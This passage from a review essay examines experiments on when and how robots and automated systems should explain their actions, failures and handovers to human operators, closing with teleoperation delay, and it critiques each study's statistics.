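Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, compared these rules in a partly collapsed building simulated in the video game Minecraft. A robot searched the rooms for victims. A participant watched its video, marked the victims on a paper floor plan and corrected the plan wherever the building had changed. The two communicated by text message. Sixty people took part, most of them students, with 15 in each of four conditions. Participants believed the robot was autonomous, but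 a trained researcher steered it and replied with scripted phrases.

The participant knew the robot's planned route in advance. In each of two 20-minute missions, there were four blocked passages and four new openings in the walls, which gave the robot reasons to leave that route. The second mission also had a collapsing wall and victims who would die after ten minutes. The conditions differed in how the robot accounted for its detours:

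- **Always explain:** the robot gave its reason for each detour without waiting for a question, and also answered questions.
- **Explain if asked:** the robot gave reasons only in answer to questions.
- **Pull prime:** the robot followed the same rule, but participants had practised asking. During training they opened the conversation with a question, whereas in the other conditions the robot opened it.
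- **Never explain:** the robot answered requests for reasons with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that".

In every condition the robot also sent status information, such as which room it would enter next.

Chiou and colleagues added the pull-prime condition after pilot tests in which most people did not ask the robot for anything. A robot that explains only when asked would never explain anything to those people. Participants in Stange and Kopp's trial were also reluctant to ask.

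Asking also takes more effort than it seems. The operator has to work out what they need to know, form a question, send it, watch for the reply and take it in. An unprompted message requires only the last two steps. Chiou and colleagues therefore expected the best results from always explaining and the worst from never explaining.

Neither happened. The condition had no significant effect on the share of victims that participants recorded correctly (p = 0.728), the accuracy of their changes to the map (p = 0.136) or their workload (p = 0.424). Trust in the robot did not differ either. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The groups also differed by chance in Minecraft experience, which averaged 3.3 out of 7 among people whose robot always explained and 5.7 among those whose robot explained if asked. If experience helped, this imbalance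 could have hidden some benefit from unprompted explanations.

The conditions differed more clearly in what people typed. Participants whose robot always explained asked the fewest questions. Those who had practised asking questions asked the most, but their extra questions were about things like the robot's location and progress, and they did not ask "why?" more often than people in the explain-if-asked condition.

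Chiou and colleagues suggest that explanations mattered little because participants could often see the robot's reasons in the video. A participant who saw rubble across a corridor already knew why the robot had turned back, and would have needed an explanation only if they had been looking down at the map when the rubble was visible. The robot and the participant also had the same goal, so a detour gave no cause for suspicion. Chiou and colleagues think explanations may matter more when goals conflict.

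If the video accounts for the result, the result may not hold for causes that a camera cannot show. For example, the inspection robot might turn back because its radio signal is fading, or because someone set a tilt limit that morning. The experiment also did not test whether reasons help people catch mistakes, because the simulated robot made none.

### The case for a moderate amount

The abstract makes a stronger claim, that performance and awareness were "best supported by a moderate level of explanations" and by the robot volunteering information. This claim rests on two results, neither of which is strong.

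The first is a comparison between two conditions, in which maps were more accurate when the robot always explained than in the pull-prime condition (p = 0.020). But always explaining did not differ significantly from never explaining, or from explaining if asked. Four conditions make six possible pairs, so even if the conditions made no difference, there would be about a 20% chance of at least one pair having a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The pull-prime group also differed both in when the robot explained and in how participants had trained, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Perhaps the pull-prime participants' extra questions took time away from the map.

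The second result comes from regressions that predicted the outcome of each mission from the messages sent during it. For explanations, both curves had the shape of an inverted U. In the regression for map accuracy, the coefficient for the number of explanations was 8.65 and the coefficient for its square was −3.80. If the regression used the raw number of explanations per mission, *n*, the predicted change in accuracy compared with no explanations is

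8.65*n* − 3.80*n*² percentage points.

| Explanations in a mission | Predicted change in map accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +4.9 points |
| 2 | +2.1 points |
| 3 | −8.3 points |

The curve for victims also peaks at one explanation. A "moderate level" would therefore mean about one explanation in 20 minutes.

These figures also leave out unprompted explanations. The researchers counted a message as an explanation only if it answered an explicit or implied "why" question. They grouped the reasons that the always-explain robot volunteered with status updates instead. By this count, participants whose robot always explained received fewer explanations than participants who had to ask for them.

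The inverted U therefore describes how often people asked why, and has little bearing on how often a robot should explain unasked. A person who has lost track of the robot will probably ask several questions and also draw a poor map, even if every answer helps. For volunteered information, the regression for victims gives a U instead of an inverted U, so a moderate amount was not best.

The experiment shows only that unprompted reasons reduced the number of questions people asked, with no detectable harm to their work. Giving reasons unprompted is therefore a sensible default when the operator can't see the agent's reason, particularly since many operators won't ask.

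### Explaining a robot before its first run

An operator could also learn how a robot behaves before it does anything surprising. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), 60 people supervised a small robot as it crossed three tabletop maps, each about a metre wide. They had to press a button if it entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. At the same time, they played Snake, a computer game they could not pause and could quickly lose by looking away.

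Before each run, half of the participants were also told that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. The robot still entered one of them in two of its three runs, each about a minute long. Rosenthal and Carter used participants' play as a measure of attention, since someone who pressed more keys and lost fewer games was presumably watching the robot less.

Over the three runs together, the explanation made no significant difference to either measure, but its effect varied significantly between runs for both key presses (p = 0.045) and lost games (p = 0.014). On the first two maps, people with the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games than people without it, while on the third map the groups performed about equally. The differences on individual maps were not significant.

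The explanation may therefore have let people watch an unfamiliar robot less, but only for about the first two minutes. By then, people without the explanation had probably learned the same thing from watching. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so something about the third map could also account for the change.

Watching a robot less is an improvement only if people still notice its mistakes. In this experiment, people who had received the explanation reported errors just as quickly as people who had not. The explanation may even have made errors easier to recognise, because people who had been told that the robot should avoid comets could judge it by that standard. They rated the robot as malfunctioning significantly more after a run with an error than after a run without one. People who had not received the explanation gave ratings after an error that fell between those two.

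Explaining early could be riskier on longer missions. An operator who hears at the start of a shift that the inspection robot avoids weak floors may look away for ten minutes at a time and miss a rare error, such as one misjudged floor in a hundred. It would be safer to also tell the operator how the robot can fail, for example that it judges floors by their shape and cannot detect rot underneath.

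### Scheduling explanations by mental effort

If explanations lose their value as people get used to a robot, a fixed rule such as "always explain" will eventually waste the operator's attention. Bairy and Fränzle, in *Efficiently Explained*, propose calculating when to explain from SEEV, the model of attention mentioned earlier. The name stands for the four things that determine where people look:

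- **Salience** is how much something stands out, like a flashing red bar.
- **Effort** is the work of moving attention to it, which is greater for a second monitor than for the next line of text.
- **Expectancy** is how often new information appears there. A moving camera picture changes constantly, and a battery gauge hardly changes at all.
- **Value** is how much the information matters to the task.

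In a common form of the model, the chance that a person attends to a source of information rises with

*s*S − *ef*EF + *ex*EX + *v*V,

where the capital letters stand for the four factors and the small letters are weights. Effort is the only factor that makes attention less likely.

Bairy and Fränzle use the model to estimate the mental workload of people in self-driving cars. An explanation takes effort to process even if the person already knows what it says. But leaving it out can also create effort, because a puzzled person will look around for the cause. If a message arrives too early, later events may make the person forget it before it is useful. Bairy and Fränzle's program represents the situation as a game between the car and a partly random model of the human, and searches for the strategy that minimizes expected workload.

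To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that reading an explanation takes an operator 2 units of effort and searching for the cause takes 10. The first time the robot turns back from the stairs, there is a 60% chance that the operator will be puzzled. If the robot stays silent, the operator spends 6 units on average, so the robot should explain. After several similar stops, the chance has fallen to 10% and the average to 1 unit, so the robot should stay silent.

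The same reasoning determines when the robot should explain. If it explains a minute in advance and the operator has a 30% chance of forgetting the message, the expected loss from the first stop is 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8 units, compared with 2 if it explains just before turning. The best time to explain is therefore as late as possible while still leaving the operator time to read and respond.

This differs from the earlier calculation, which compared the time spent reading with the time wasted on a wrong remedy. Bairy and Fränzle minimise effort, which is reasonable for a passenger, who loses nothing by never wondering why the car slowed down. But an operator who never wonders why the robot stopped may be missing a dirty scanner, and a schedule based only on effort would omit the explanation because the operator wasn't curious. For supervision, the calculation would also have to include the harm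 from errors that the operator fails to notice.

### How long a person needs

An earlier version of the model predicted that people need about 3 seconds to process a simple explanation. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction with a computer game that 17 people played in a university shop. The name of a colour appeared for two seconds, and players then steered between three lanes to collect coins of that colour. On average they took 2.58 seconds to respond. Bairy and colleagues conclude that this result validates the 3-second prediction.

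The result is compatible with the prediction but does not test it well. The experiment did not compare different lead times, so it cannot show that 3 seconds works better than 2 or 5. It did not compare different workloads either. Players rated their workload once, after finishing, and on average found the game moderately demanding. Those who reported more mental demand also tended to report more effort and frustration, but 17 players are too few to establish that this holds more generally. The published significance levels look too favourable. For example, the correlation of 0.45 between mental demand and frustration would not be significant with 17 players.

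A window based on an average would also be too short for slower people. More importantly, "red" is an instruction, while someone who reads "stairs unsafe, taking the ramp" has to connect the message with the scene and decide whether they agree. Three seconds is best treated as a rough minimum for a one-word cue, and an explanation needs longer.

The best time to explain also depends on the explanation's purpose. Bairy and colleagues cite a 2024 study of AI systems in which explanations given beforehand helped people anticipate bias, while those given afterwards helped them understand what had happened. People who received both had the best-calibrated trust. An operator might similarly want a short reason before the robot changes its route, when there is still time to object, and a fuller account once it has stopped.

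### Advance notice of a takeover

Timing matters most when the agent is about to hand over control. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) studied this in a driving simulator. Twenty-three people aged 21 to 29 played a number game on a tablet while the car drove itself towards a construction zone. A beep signalled them to take over 15 seconds before the zone. During those 15 seconds they also had to deal with a hazard, such as a car swerving between lanes.

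Each person experienced four kinds of handover. In the first two, the car spoke 30 seconds before the zone, giving 15 seconds more warning than the beep alone. In one of these it only announced that a handover was coming, and in the other it also explained why. In the third, the car gave the explanation straight after the beep, and in the fourth there was only the beep.

| Type of handover | First signal | Average rank (1 is best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
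|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 15 s ahead | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 15 s ahead | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Notice, then beep | 30 s ahead | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice with explanation, then beep | 30 s ahead | 1.70 | 5.35 |

People clearly preferred the earlier warning and cared much less whether it came with an explanation. Thirteen of the 23 ranked the earlier warning with an explanation first, but its average rank was not significantly better than that of the earlier warning alone (p = 0.648).

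The ratings of time pressure give reason to doubt even that small preference. People felt least rushed when they had notice without an explanation. When the notice included an explanation, they rated time pressure more than twice as high, close to the rating for an explanation after the beep. Wiehr and colleagues report a significant difference across the four conditions but no tests of individual pairs, so this comparison is tentative. It does fit the interviews, in which eight people said notice with an explanation took too long or contained too much information. One person preferred notice alone because it left them free to form their own idea of the situation.

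The length of the message probably made this worse. The example explanation describes the swerving car and its recent lane changes, suggests that the driver may be ill or drunk, and ends with an instruction to take over before the construction zone. In English it is 35 words long and takes about 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. After the beep, that leaves almost no time before the zone. One participant who forgot to take over recalled, "I forgot because the explanation distracted me."

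These are preferences and questionnaire answers, and the published results do not include how well people drove. Among the workload and trust ratings, only time pressure differed significantly. The researchers had planned for 48 participants but stopped early because of the pandemic.

Wiehr and colleagues also cite research that suggests there may be little time for an explanation. Across 25 studies, mostly of urgent takeovers, people had an average of 6.4 seconds to take control and reacted in about 3. In another study, drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control of the car. A person can therefore take the wheel long before they are ready to drive well. An explanation during that period competes with the road for the driver's attention. However, Bairy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which explaining 14 seconds after the request improved people's awareness of the situation.

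An agent can give early notice only of events it can predict. At city speeds, a car travels 300 to 800 metres in 30 seconds, and no car can predict that far ahead that another driver will run a red light. The inspection robot could give plenty of notice that its battery will not last or that it will lose radio contact. But if a step gives way under it, the robot may only have time to send "take over" and have to give the reason once it is stable.

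Letting the operator choose the moment would avoid part of the problem. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report, tested 24 military pilots on four simulated cockpit tasks at once. When the estimated workload became too high or too low, the system either moved a task between the pilot and the automation or suggested the change and let the pilot decide. On questions about their understanding of the situation, pilots who made the decision scored 0.85 and 0.82 out of 1, depending on the display, while pilots whose system decided for them scored 0.70 and 0.57. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because one question was about which tasks the system had automated, and people tend to remember choices they made themselves.

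Vogl and colleagues also recommend hiding the automation's reasoning during busy periods and showing it on request or in selected phases of a flight. Their experiment gives little support for this, because the panel was either shown for a whole session or not shown at all, so its timing never varied. They report that the panel increased workload and made it harder for pilots to predict what would happen next. But pilots' overall workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.765), and the averages in the report show better predictions with the panel (0.72 and 0.54) than without it (0.21 and 0.36).

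### When an alert or status message is enough

Even without the agent's reasons, people in most of these experiments had a good deal of information from a live video, a warning or regular updates. This raises the question of when such information is enough.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people each monitored three to nine simulated driverless vehicles at once. When a vehicle stopped, the participant had to decide whether to call in a remote driver. Each vehicle's video had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary and a text message giving the reason, such as "Stopped In Congestion". The border around the video was green while the vehicle was moving. It usually turned amber after the vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds, meaning the stop was probably temporary, and red if the vehicle might be stuck.

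In each 15-minute trial, the border of one vehicle did not change during its final stop. People called for a driver more often when the border did not change, both when the vehicle was supposed to need help (p = 0.004) and when it was not (p = 0.002), although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more vehicles in need of help. They suggest that people feel a growing urge to act while a vehicle is stationary and the situation remains unresolved, and that the amber border reassured people by making the vehicle seem aware of its position.

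A simpler explanation is that participants were responding to an apparent fault. They had learned that green meant the vehicle was not stopped, so a green border on a stationary vehicle was wrong, and calling for help was reasonable. The stops without an alert also always came last in the trial, when people may have been tired or more willing to intervene. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people notice when status information contradicts what they see than that amber borders are calming.

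But the alert also made people less likely to call for help when they should have. An operator who reads "probably temporary" on the inspection robot's display may leave the robot stuck for longer.

The text messages seem to have mattered more than the border. When a message indicated that a vehicle needed assistance, participants called a driver 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time. But these messages combined a reason with a judgment about whether the vehicle needed help, as in "Stopped At Accident - Assistance Needed", so participants could have followed the judgment and ignored the reason. Testing whether the reason helped would require comparing "assistance needed" with and without it.

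Explanations also go out of date as a stop continues. Stops for passengers getting in or out accounted for 54% of all unnecessary calls. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants complained that they could not tell whether the passengers were making progress. The longer any vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to call (a correlation of 0.83). In these cases they already had an explanation and wanted newer status information. If the inspection robot stops to let dust settle, an update after a minute will help the operator more than a longer explanation at the start.

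Bogg and Birrell propose that a vehicle should confirm when everything is normal and send nothing when it is unsure. This could reduce unnecessary calls, but it would be risky for a robot with an unreliable radio link, because silence could mean that the robot is unsure, that the link has failed or that the message is late. An operator watching nine screens may also not notice the silence.

An alert can help even without words. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated car or drone as up to three others converged on it. They used camera pictures, a vest whose vibrations showed the direction of each hazard, or both. People rated their situation awareness higher with the vest alone than with the pictures alone, a fairly large difference (Hedges' *g* = 0.77, interpreted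 like Cohen's *d*). Ratings with both were about as high as with the vest alone.

Workload did not differ significantly between the three displays, though the experiment had little chance of detecting a small difference. On the part of the awareness questionnaire about how well people understood the situation, the vest and pictures together significantly improved ratings compared with the pictures alone, but the vest alone did not. All of these measures are self-ratings. Participants also described how many hazards there were and where they came from, but the published analysis does not report how accurate these descriptions were.

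Wang and colleagues did not test explanations, but their results suggest that a signal can be enough to direct attention and that people need something more to make sense of what they find. For a hazard, directing attention may be enough. If a beam is about to hit the inspection robot from the left, the operator should move the robot regardless of why the beam fell, and a vibration on the left side conveys the need to move faster than a sentence does.

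When a robot stops, by contrast, the right response depends on the cause, which an alert does not reveal. The camera picture sometimes shows the cause, as it did for the blocked corridors in Chiou and colleagues' building. An unprompted explanation is most likely to be worth the interruption when several causes would look the same on screen but call for different responses, and the operator has time to read it.

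## Experiments on explaining failures to the person who must fix them

When a robot fails, a person often has to step in, and the right fix depends on the cause. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that cannot pick up a screw. A co-worker should move the bin closer if it is out of the arm's reach, or clear away whatever is blocking the robot's view. From across the room, the robot looks idle in both cases, and it will fail again if the co-worker guesses the wrong cause.

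Failure is the strongest practical case for explanations, because an operator who doesn't know the cause may be unable to get the robot working again. Failures also suit experiments, because each has a known cause and remedy that researchers can check people's answers against.

### Checking assumptions before acting

The screw robot runs on a behavior tree, a program that divides a goal into subgoals and then into single actions. For example, "pick screw" includes detecting the screw, moving the arm and closing the gripper. The tree can identify which action failed but not why it failed. The robot can report that it could not pick up the screw because it could not detect the screw, but that explanation would be true whether the bin was empty or the camera was blocked.

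LeMasurier and colleagues added assumption checkers, extra nodes in the tree that test the conditions an action relies on. In the branch for detecting a screw, one checker runs throughout and tests whether the head camera is still sending new pictures. Others test a condition before an action starts or the result after it ends. If a check fails, the robot tries the branch again, up to three times. It can also warn that the next step will not work and say why, for example because the bin is empty.

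Designers add these checkers by hand, so the robot can only report problems that somebody anticipated. A checker that relies on a dirty scanner will also give false warnings, unless another checker tests the scanner.

LeMasurier and colleagues showed 186 online participants three videos each of a robot failing to move a screw from a bin to a tray. In one video, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In another, it named the action that had failed. In the third, it used assumption checkers to warn of the problem before the failure. Each participant saw every type of message and every type of failure once, and picked the cause of each failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

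| Cause of failure | Failure message only | Explanation afterwards | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin during the search | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Explaining the failure afterwards helped little, and when the bin was empty it misled many people. After hearing that the robot could not detect a screw, 52% wrongly concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to see, compared with 5% of people who heard only the failure message. The explanation was true, but a co-worker who relied on it would have inspected the camera instead of fetching more screws.

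Participants also preferred the warning, which was the favourite of 127 people, against 49 for the later explanation and 7 for the bare message. Average trust in the robot was 4.5 out of 7 with the warning, 4.1 with the later explanation and 3.7 with the bare message. People were fairly confident in their diagnoses whatever they had heard. Those who heard only the bare message rated their confidence at 5.2 out of 7, although most of them were wrong. Operators' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they need an explanation.

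The experiment cannot show that warning people early is better, because the warning also gave a better reason. It described the condition that made the action fail, whereas the later explanation named the action that failed. Separating timing from content would require also testing an early warning without a reason and a late explanation with the full reason. Content probably accounts for most of the improvement in diagnosis, since participants answered after the video, when everyone had heard the robot's message.

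The content of a message seems to have affected how participants rated its timing. The robot gave the bare message and the later explanation at the same point, but participants rated the explanation's timing as more appropriate (4.4 against 3.8 out of 7). An early warning lets somebody refill the bin before the robot has to stop, but participants couldn't benefit from this because they watched videos and didn't fix anything themselves.

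### Naming the cause

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) varied the content of explanations but kept their timing the same. Seventy non-experts saw a simulated robot fail to move objects, such as a milk carton, from a table to a kitchen counter. They diagnosed six failures without explanations and then twelve more, choosing a cause and a remedy each time. For the last twelve, one group still had no explanation, and the others had one of four types. These are shortened examples for a hidden object.

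| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed action | "Could not find the object." |
| Failed action and cause | "Could not find the object because it is hidden." |
| History and failed action | "Finished scanning but could not find the object." |
| History, failed action and cause | "Finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden." |

Explanations that included the cause improved people's diagnoses more than explanations without it (p = 0.014). They also helped people choose the right remedy, compared with no explanation (p = 0.007). Das and colleagues recommend including the history as well, but the evidence is weaker. People who received the history did better than those who received nothing, but about half of the people given the history had also received the cause, which could account for the difference.

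The fullest explanations helped people diagnose both faults visible in the scene, such as a hidden object, and faults in the robot's hardware or software. Compared with no explanation, they significantly improved people's choice of remedy only for hardware or software faults (p = 0.044). This fits Chiou and colleagues' suggestion that explanations matter less when the reason is visible in the robot's video.

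Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, adapted these explanations for a robot inspecting a site far from its operator. They analysed responses from 238 online participants, who watched videos of simulated missions and read the robot's account of each. Five of the seven missions failed, one because the battery ran low. Before and after reading each account, participants identified what had happened, so the change in their answers measures what the text added to the video.

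Accounts that gave the cause made people's diagnoses significantly more accurate. Accounts that gave the failed action without the cause made diagnoses slightly but not significantly less accurate, whether or not they included the history. But including the history without the cause made people significantly more confident. An operator who reads that the robot set off, slowed down and stopped may feel well informed without knowing any more about why it stopped.

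The history was more useful when given with the cause. People who received both trusted the robot most, and significantly more than people who received only the failed action. However, Robb and colleagues do not report a significant gain in accuracy from adding the history to the cause. Their participants had just watched the mission, so they already knew most of the history. It might help more when an operator returns to a robot that stopped ten minutes earlier.

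### Carrying out the repair

Choosing a remedy from a list is easier than carrying it out. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) asked 55 people who had never worked physically with robots to help a robot put household objects on a shelf. Over four rounds, the robot failed to pick up some objects, carry others and place others. Each time, it shook its head and asked for help, usually after explaining the problem.

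How much the explanation helped depended on the type of failure. When the robot could not grip an object, people could see what to do, and in the last two rounds everyone handed it over correctly, whatever the robot had said. When the robot could not place an object, it was because the right spot on the shelf was beyond its reach. Khanna and colleagues think that many people missed this and wrongly put the object on the upper shelf. The table shows results for the three groups of 11 people whose robots gave the same level of explanation throughout.

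| What the robot said when it could not place an object | Success in the last two rounds |
|---|---|
| It could not place the object, and the person should do it | 18% in both |
| The same, with the reason that the spot was out of reach | 36% and 45% |
| The reason, what it could still do, and a request to use the spot it could not reach | 73% in both |

People who heard the shortest message had also succeeded 18% of the time in the first round, so practice did not teach them what they were doing wrong. They might not have complained either, since satisfaction with the explanations after the first round did not differ significantly between the short, medium and full versions (p = 0.29), even though people who heard the full version had placed far more objects correctly than those who heard the short one.

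The fullest message also contained the clearest instruction, so some of its benefit may have come from telling people where to put the object. If a robot can identify the right fix, a precise request may provide most of the benefit of an explanation. The reason matters more when the proposed fix might be wrong, because the operator can check the reason before acting on the request.

Two other groups began with full explanations, which the robot then shortened. Their success rates at placing objects in the last two rounds ranged from 18% to 64%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that these groups did about as well as the group that always had full explanations, but each group had only 11 people, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for that. They also report that people did worse once the robot stopped explaining altogether. A robot that shortens its explanations should therefore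 check that people are still choosing the right remedy.

A precise request can still fail if the helper doesn't know the robot. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested this with an online game in which people wrote help requests on a robot's behalf and others tried to carry them out. Only some helpers could see reference information, such as labels on the robot's parts. On the 321 requests given to both kinds of helper, those with the information succeeded 77% of the time and those without it 60%, even though the writers knew that helpers might lack it.

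The gap was widest when helpers had to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak". Helpers without labels did better if the request also described the part's colour or shape. Requests written by three AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, left a similar gap, with success rates of 74% with labels and 58% without. "Clean the scanner" may be enough for the inspection robot's usual operator, but a firefighter standing next to the robot may need to know that the scanner is the black dome on top.

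### Adding counterfactuals

Naming the cause of a failure helps, but adding more to the explanation may not. Love and colleagues left a robot for four days in the entrance hall of a university building, where it tried to start conversations with passers-by. Its program scored each person on how engaged they seemed and how likely the detection was to be correct. The robot greeted the person with the highest score, or nobody in particular if all the scores were too low.

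Ninety-two people who approached the robot saw a picture of its latest decision on its tablet. One group read only what the robot had decided, such as to try talking to person A. A second group also read the reason, for example that A was looking at the robot. The third group read the reason and a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have chosen person B if A had been looking away. Everyone then had to predict what the robot would do if another person were present.

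A wrong answer scored −1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a right answer scored 1. The average score was 0.06 without a reason, 0.23 with one, and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual. Love and colleagues conclude that reasons helped people predict the robot's behavior and that counterfactuals may have cancelled the benefit. They suggest that the extra sentence was too much to take in, or that it wrongly made people think the robot would have preferred to talk to someone else.

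Both effects are uncertain. They are significant in the published regressions, but the averages are close and individual scores vary widely. A simple comparison of the groups with and without a reason gives a p-value of about 0.47, so chance could easily account for the difference. Still, the experiment suggests that designers shouldn't assume a counterfactual will help.

Prediction is also a different task from repair. A counterfactual about a failure can point to the remedy, which may make it worth the extra words, while a passer-by can't act on knowing whom a robot would have greeted instead.

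### Explanations from an approximating model

All this assumes that the robot's stated reason is correct. That is hard to ensure when the robot's control software is complicated, belongs to another company or changes often. One solution is to train a simpler program, called a surrogate model, to imitate the robot's decisions, and then explain the simpler program. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* (Gavriilidis, 2025), a Heriot-Watt University thesis, develops this approach for remote robots, such as those that inspect underwater pipelines.

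An earlier paper by the same researcher and others shows how it works. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, recorded 10 simulated missions by uncrewed boats. Their program then produced explanations in four steps:

1. It took five facts about the boat's state, such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle.
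2. A decision tree, which works through a series of simple questions, used these facts to predict which of six behaviors the boat was carrying out, such as surveying an area or avoiding an obstacle.
3. A second method estimated how much each fact had contributed to the prediction.
4. The program turned the most important facts into a sentence for the operator.

The tree identified the boat's behavior correctly 90% of the time in simulation and 99% in a trial with real boats on the Charles River in Boston. The trial left out one of the behaviors that the tree had sometimes confused in simulation, so it may have been an easier test. In one simulated mission, the tree did not detect that the boat had started its survey, and the program gave the operator a false explanation. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the five facts left out part of the boat's internal state that would have distinguished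 surveying from traveling.

These figures also measure how often the tree identified the behavior, not how often it gave the right reason. Suppose the inspection robot turns back whenever its radio signal is weak, and the signal is always weak near the stairs. A surrogate model whose inputs include the robot's position but not its signal strength could predict every turn but wrongly give the stairs as the cause. The operator might then send someone to inspect the stairs when the robot needs a better antenna.

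Comparing predicted with actual behavior would catch some errors, such as the mistake about the survey, but not a wrong reason for a correctly predicted turn. Researchers could test the reasons by changing one condition at a time. If boosting the radio signal stops the robot from turning back at the stairs, the stairs were not the cause.

### Acting on a wrong diagnosis

Other ways of generating explanations also make mistakes. Das and colleagues trained a model to explain failures in a kitchen and tested it on failures in an office, where 82% of its explanations were correct. The model sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects. Both problems can stop a robot arm from reaching the object, but the first is fixed by moving the object closer and the second by clearing space around it.

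*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a system in which a language model uses information from the robot's software. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object, but only 78% of its suggested remedies were right. An AI model without this information did considerably worse. In the earlier worked example of a stopped robot, explanations of similar accuracy saved time when the operator was unsure of the cause and wasted it when the operator was already fairly sure.

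Such errors matter less if people notice them, but people often don't. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, trained 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, a program diagnosed the fault and offered to start the repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and the researchers warned them to do so every time.

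The program gave a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones in a row. Of the students who had never seen it fail, 20% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with only 5% of those who had seen it give a wrong one at the start of the session. Showing operators a wrong explanation during training may therefore be an easy way to make them more careful.

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Most of these five seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". An operator might likewise look at the camera picture, as instructed, and still approve a detour around a gap that isn't there.

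*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how a wrong diagnosis prolongs the operator's work in the same simulator. A repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the affected system by hand. If the diagnosis was wrong, the alarm stays red and manual control continues until the operator orders the correct repair and it finishes. In earlier experiments with similar tasks, between 21% and 75% of people followed a wrong diagnosis.

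A wrong diagnosis can also be worse than none. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. A program that diagnosed the location helped them when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots with no program. This was mostly because they followed the program even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The operator of a remote robot has no such sensations to contradict a wrong explanation. If the robot stops at a real gap but reports a scanner error, the operator may override the stop and drive it over the edge.

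## Direct teleoperation: delay, lost contact and altered commands

Unlike an operator who overrides a stop, an operator on a slow link may not know whether the robot stopped on purpose. When they push the stick and the picture doesn't change, four possible causes look the same for the first few seconds: the command may be late, the link may have lost it, the robot may have rejected it, or the robot's software may have replaced it with a different one.

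### What a two-second delay does

Suppose a command takes one second to reach the inspection robot, and the picture takes one second to come back. Some operators work with longer delays. Du, Vann and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays*, report delays of at least half a second for robots in low Earth orbit, and 5 to 10 seconds for work in Earth orbit when signals pass through several transmission points.

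In this invented example, the robot has to turn 20° left to face a doorway. Each command turns it 20° in half a second.

| Time | At the operator's desk | At the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The operator sends a left turn | The robot stands still |
| 1.0 s | The picture shows no change | The command arrives and the turn begins |
| 1.5 s | The picture still shows no change, so the operator sends the command again | The robot faces the doorway |
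| 2.5 s | The picture shows the robot facing the doorway | The second command arrives and the robot turns away |
| 4.0 s | The picture shows the robot 20° past the doorway, and the operator sends a right turn | The robot stands still, facing the wall |
| 5.0 s | The picture shows no change | The right turn begins |
| 6.5 s | The picture shows the robot facing the doorway again | The robot faces the doorway |

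An operator who sent one command and waited would have finished after 2.5 seconds. Sending it twice cost four more.

It is hard to know how long to wait when the delay varies. If the link usually takes two seconds but sometimes six, the operator can learn little from a still picture until six seconds have passed. The operator then has to choose whether to resend the command, which is right if the link lost it, or look for another way through, which is right if the robot refused it.

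A short reply from the robot, such as "received", "refused because of a gap ahead" or "slowed because of a beam", would show the operator what happened to the command. The reply travels over the same link as the picture, so it can't arrive in less than 2.0 seconds, but the screen in the van can immediately show that the command has gone out and when to expect a result. "Received" is only status information, but it is enough to stop the operator from sending the command twice. A reason becomes useful when the robot has refused or changed the command.

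### How much delay people can absorb

Much shorter delays also do harm. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), operators moved a simulated robot hand to randomly placed targets, with ten trials in each condition. The team added delay to the roughly 33 milliseconds built into the system. These are the approximate times for the smallest targets (2 cm).

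| Added delay | Average time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| None | 13 s |
| 200 ms | 26 s |
| 800 ms | 62 s |

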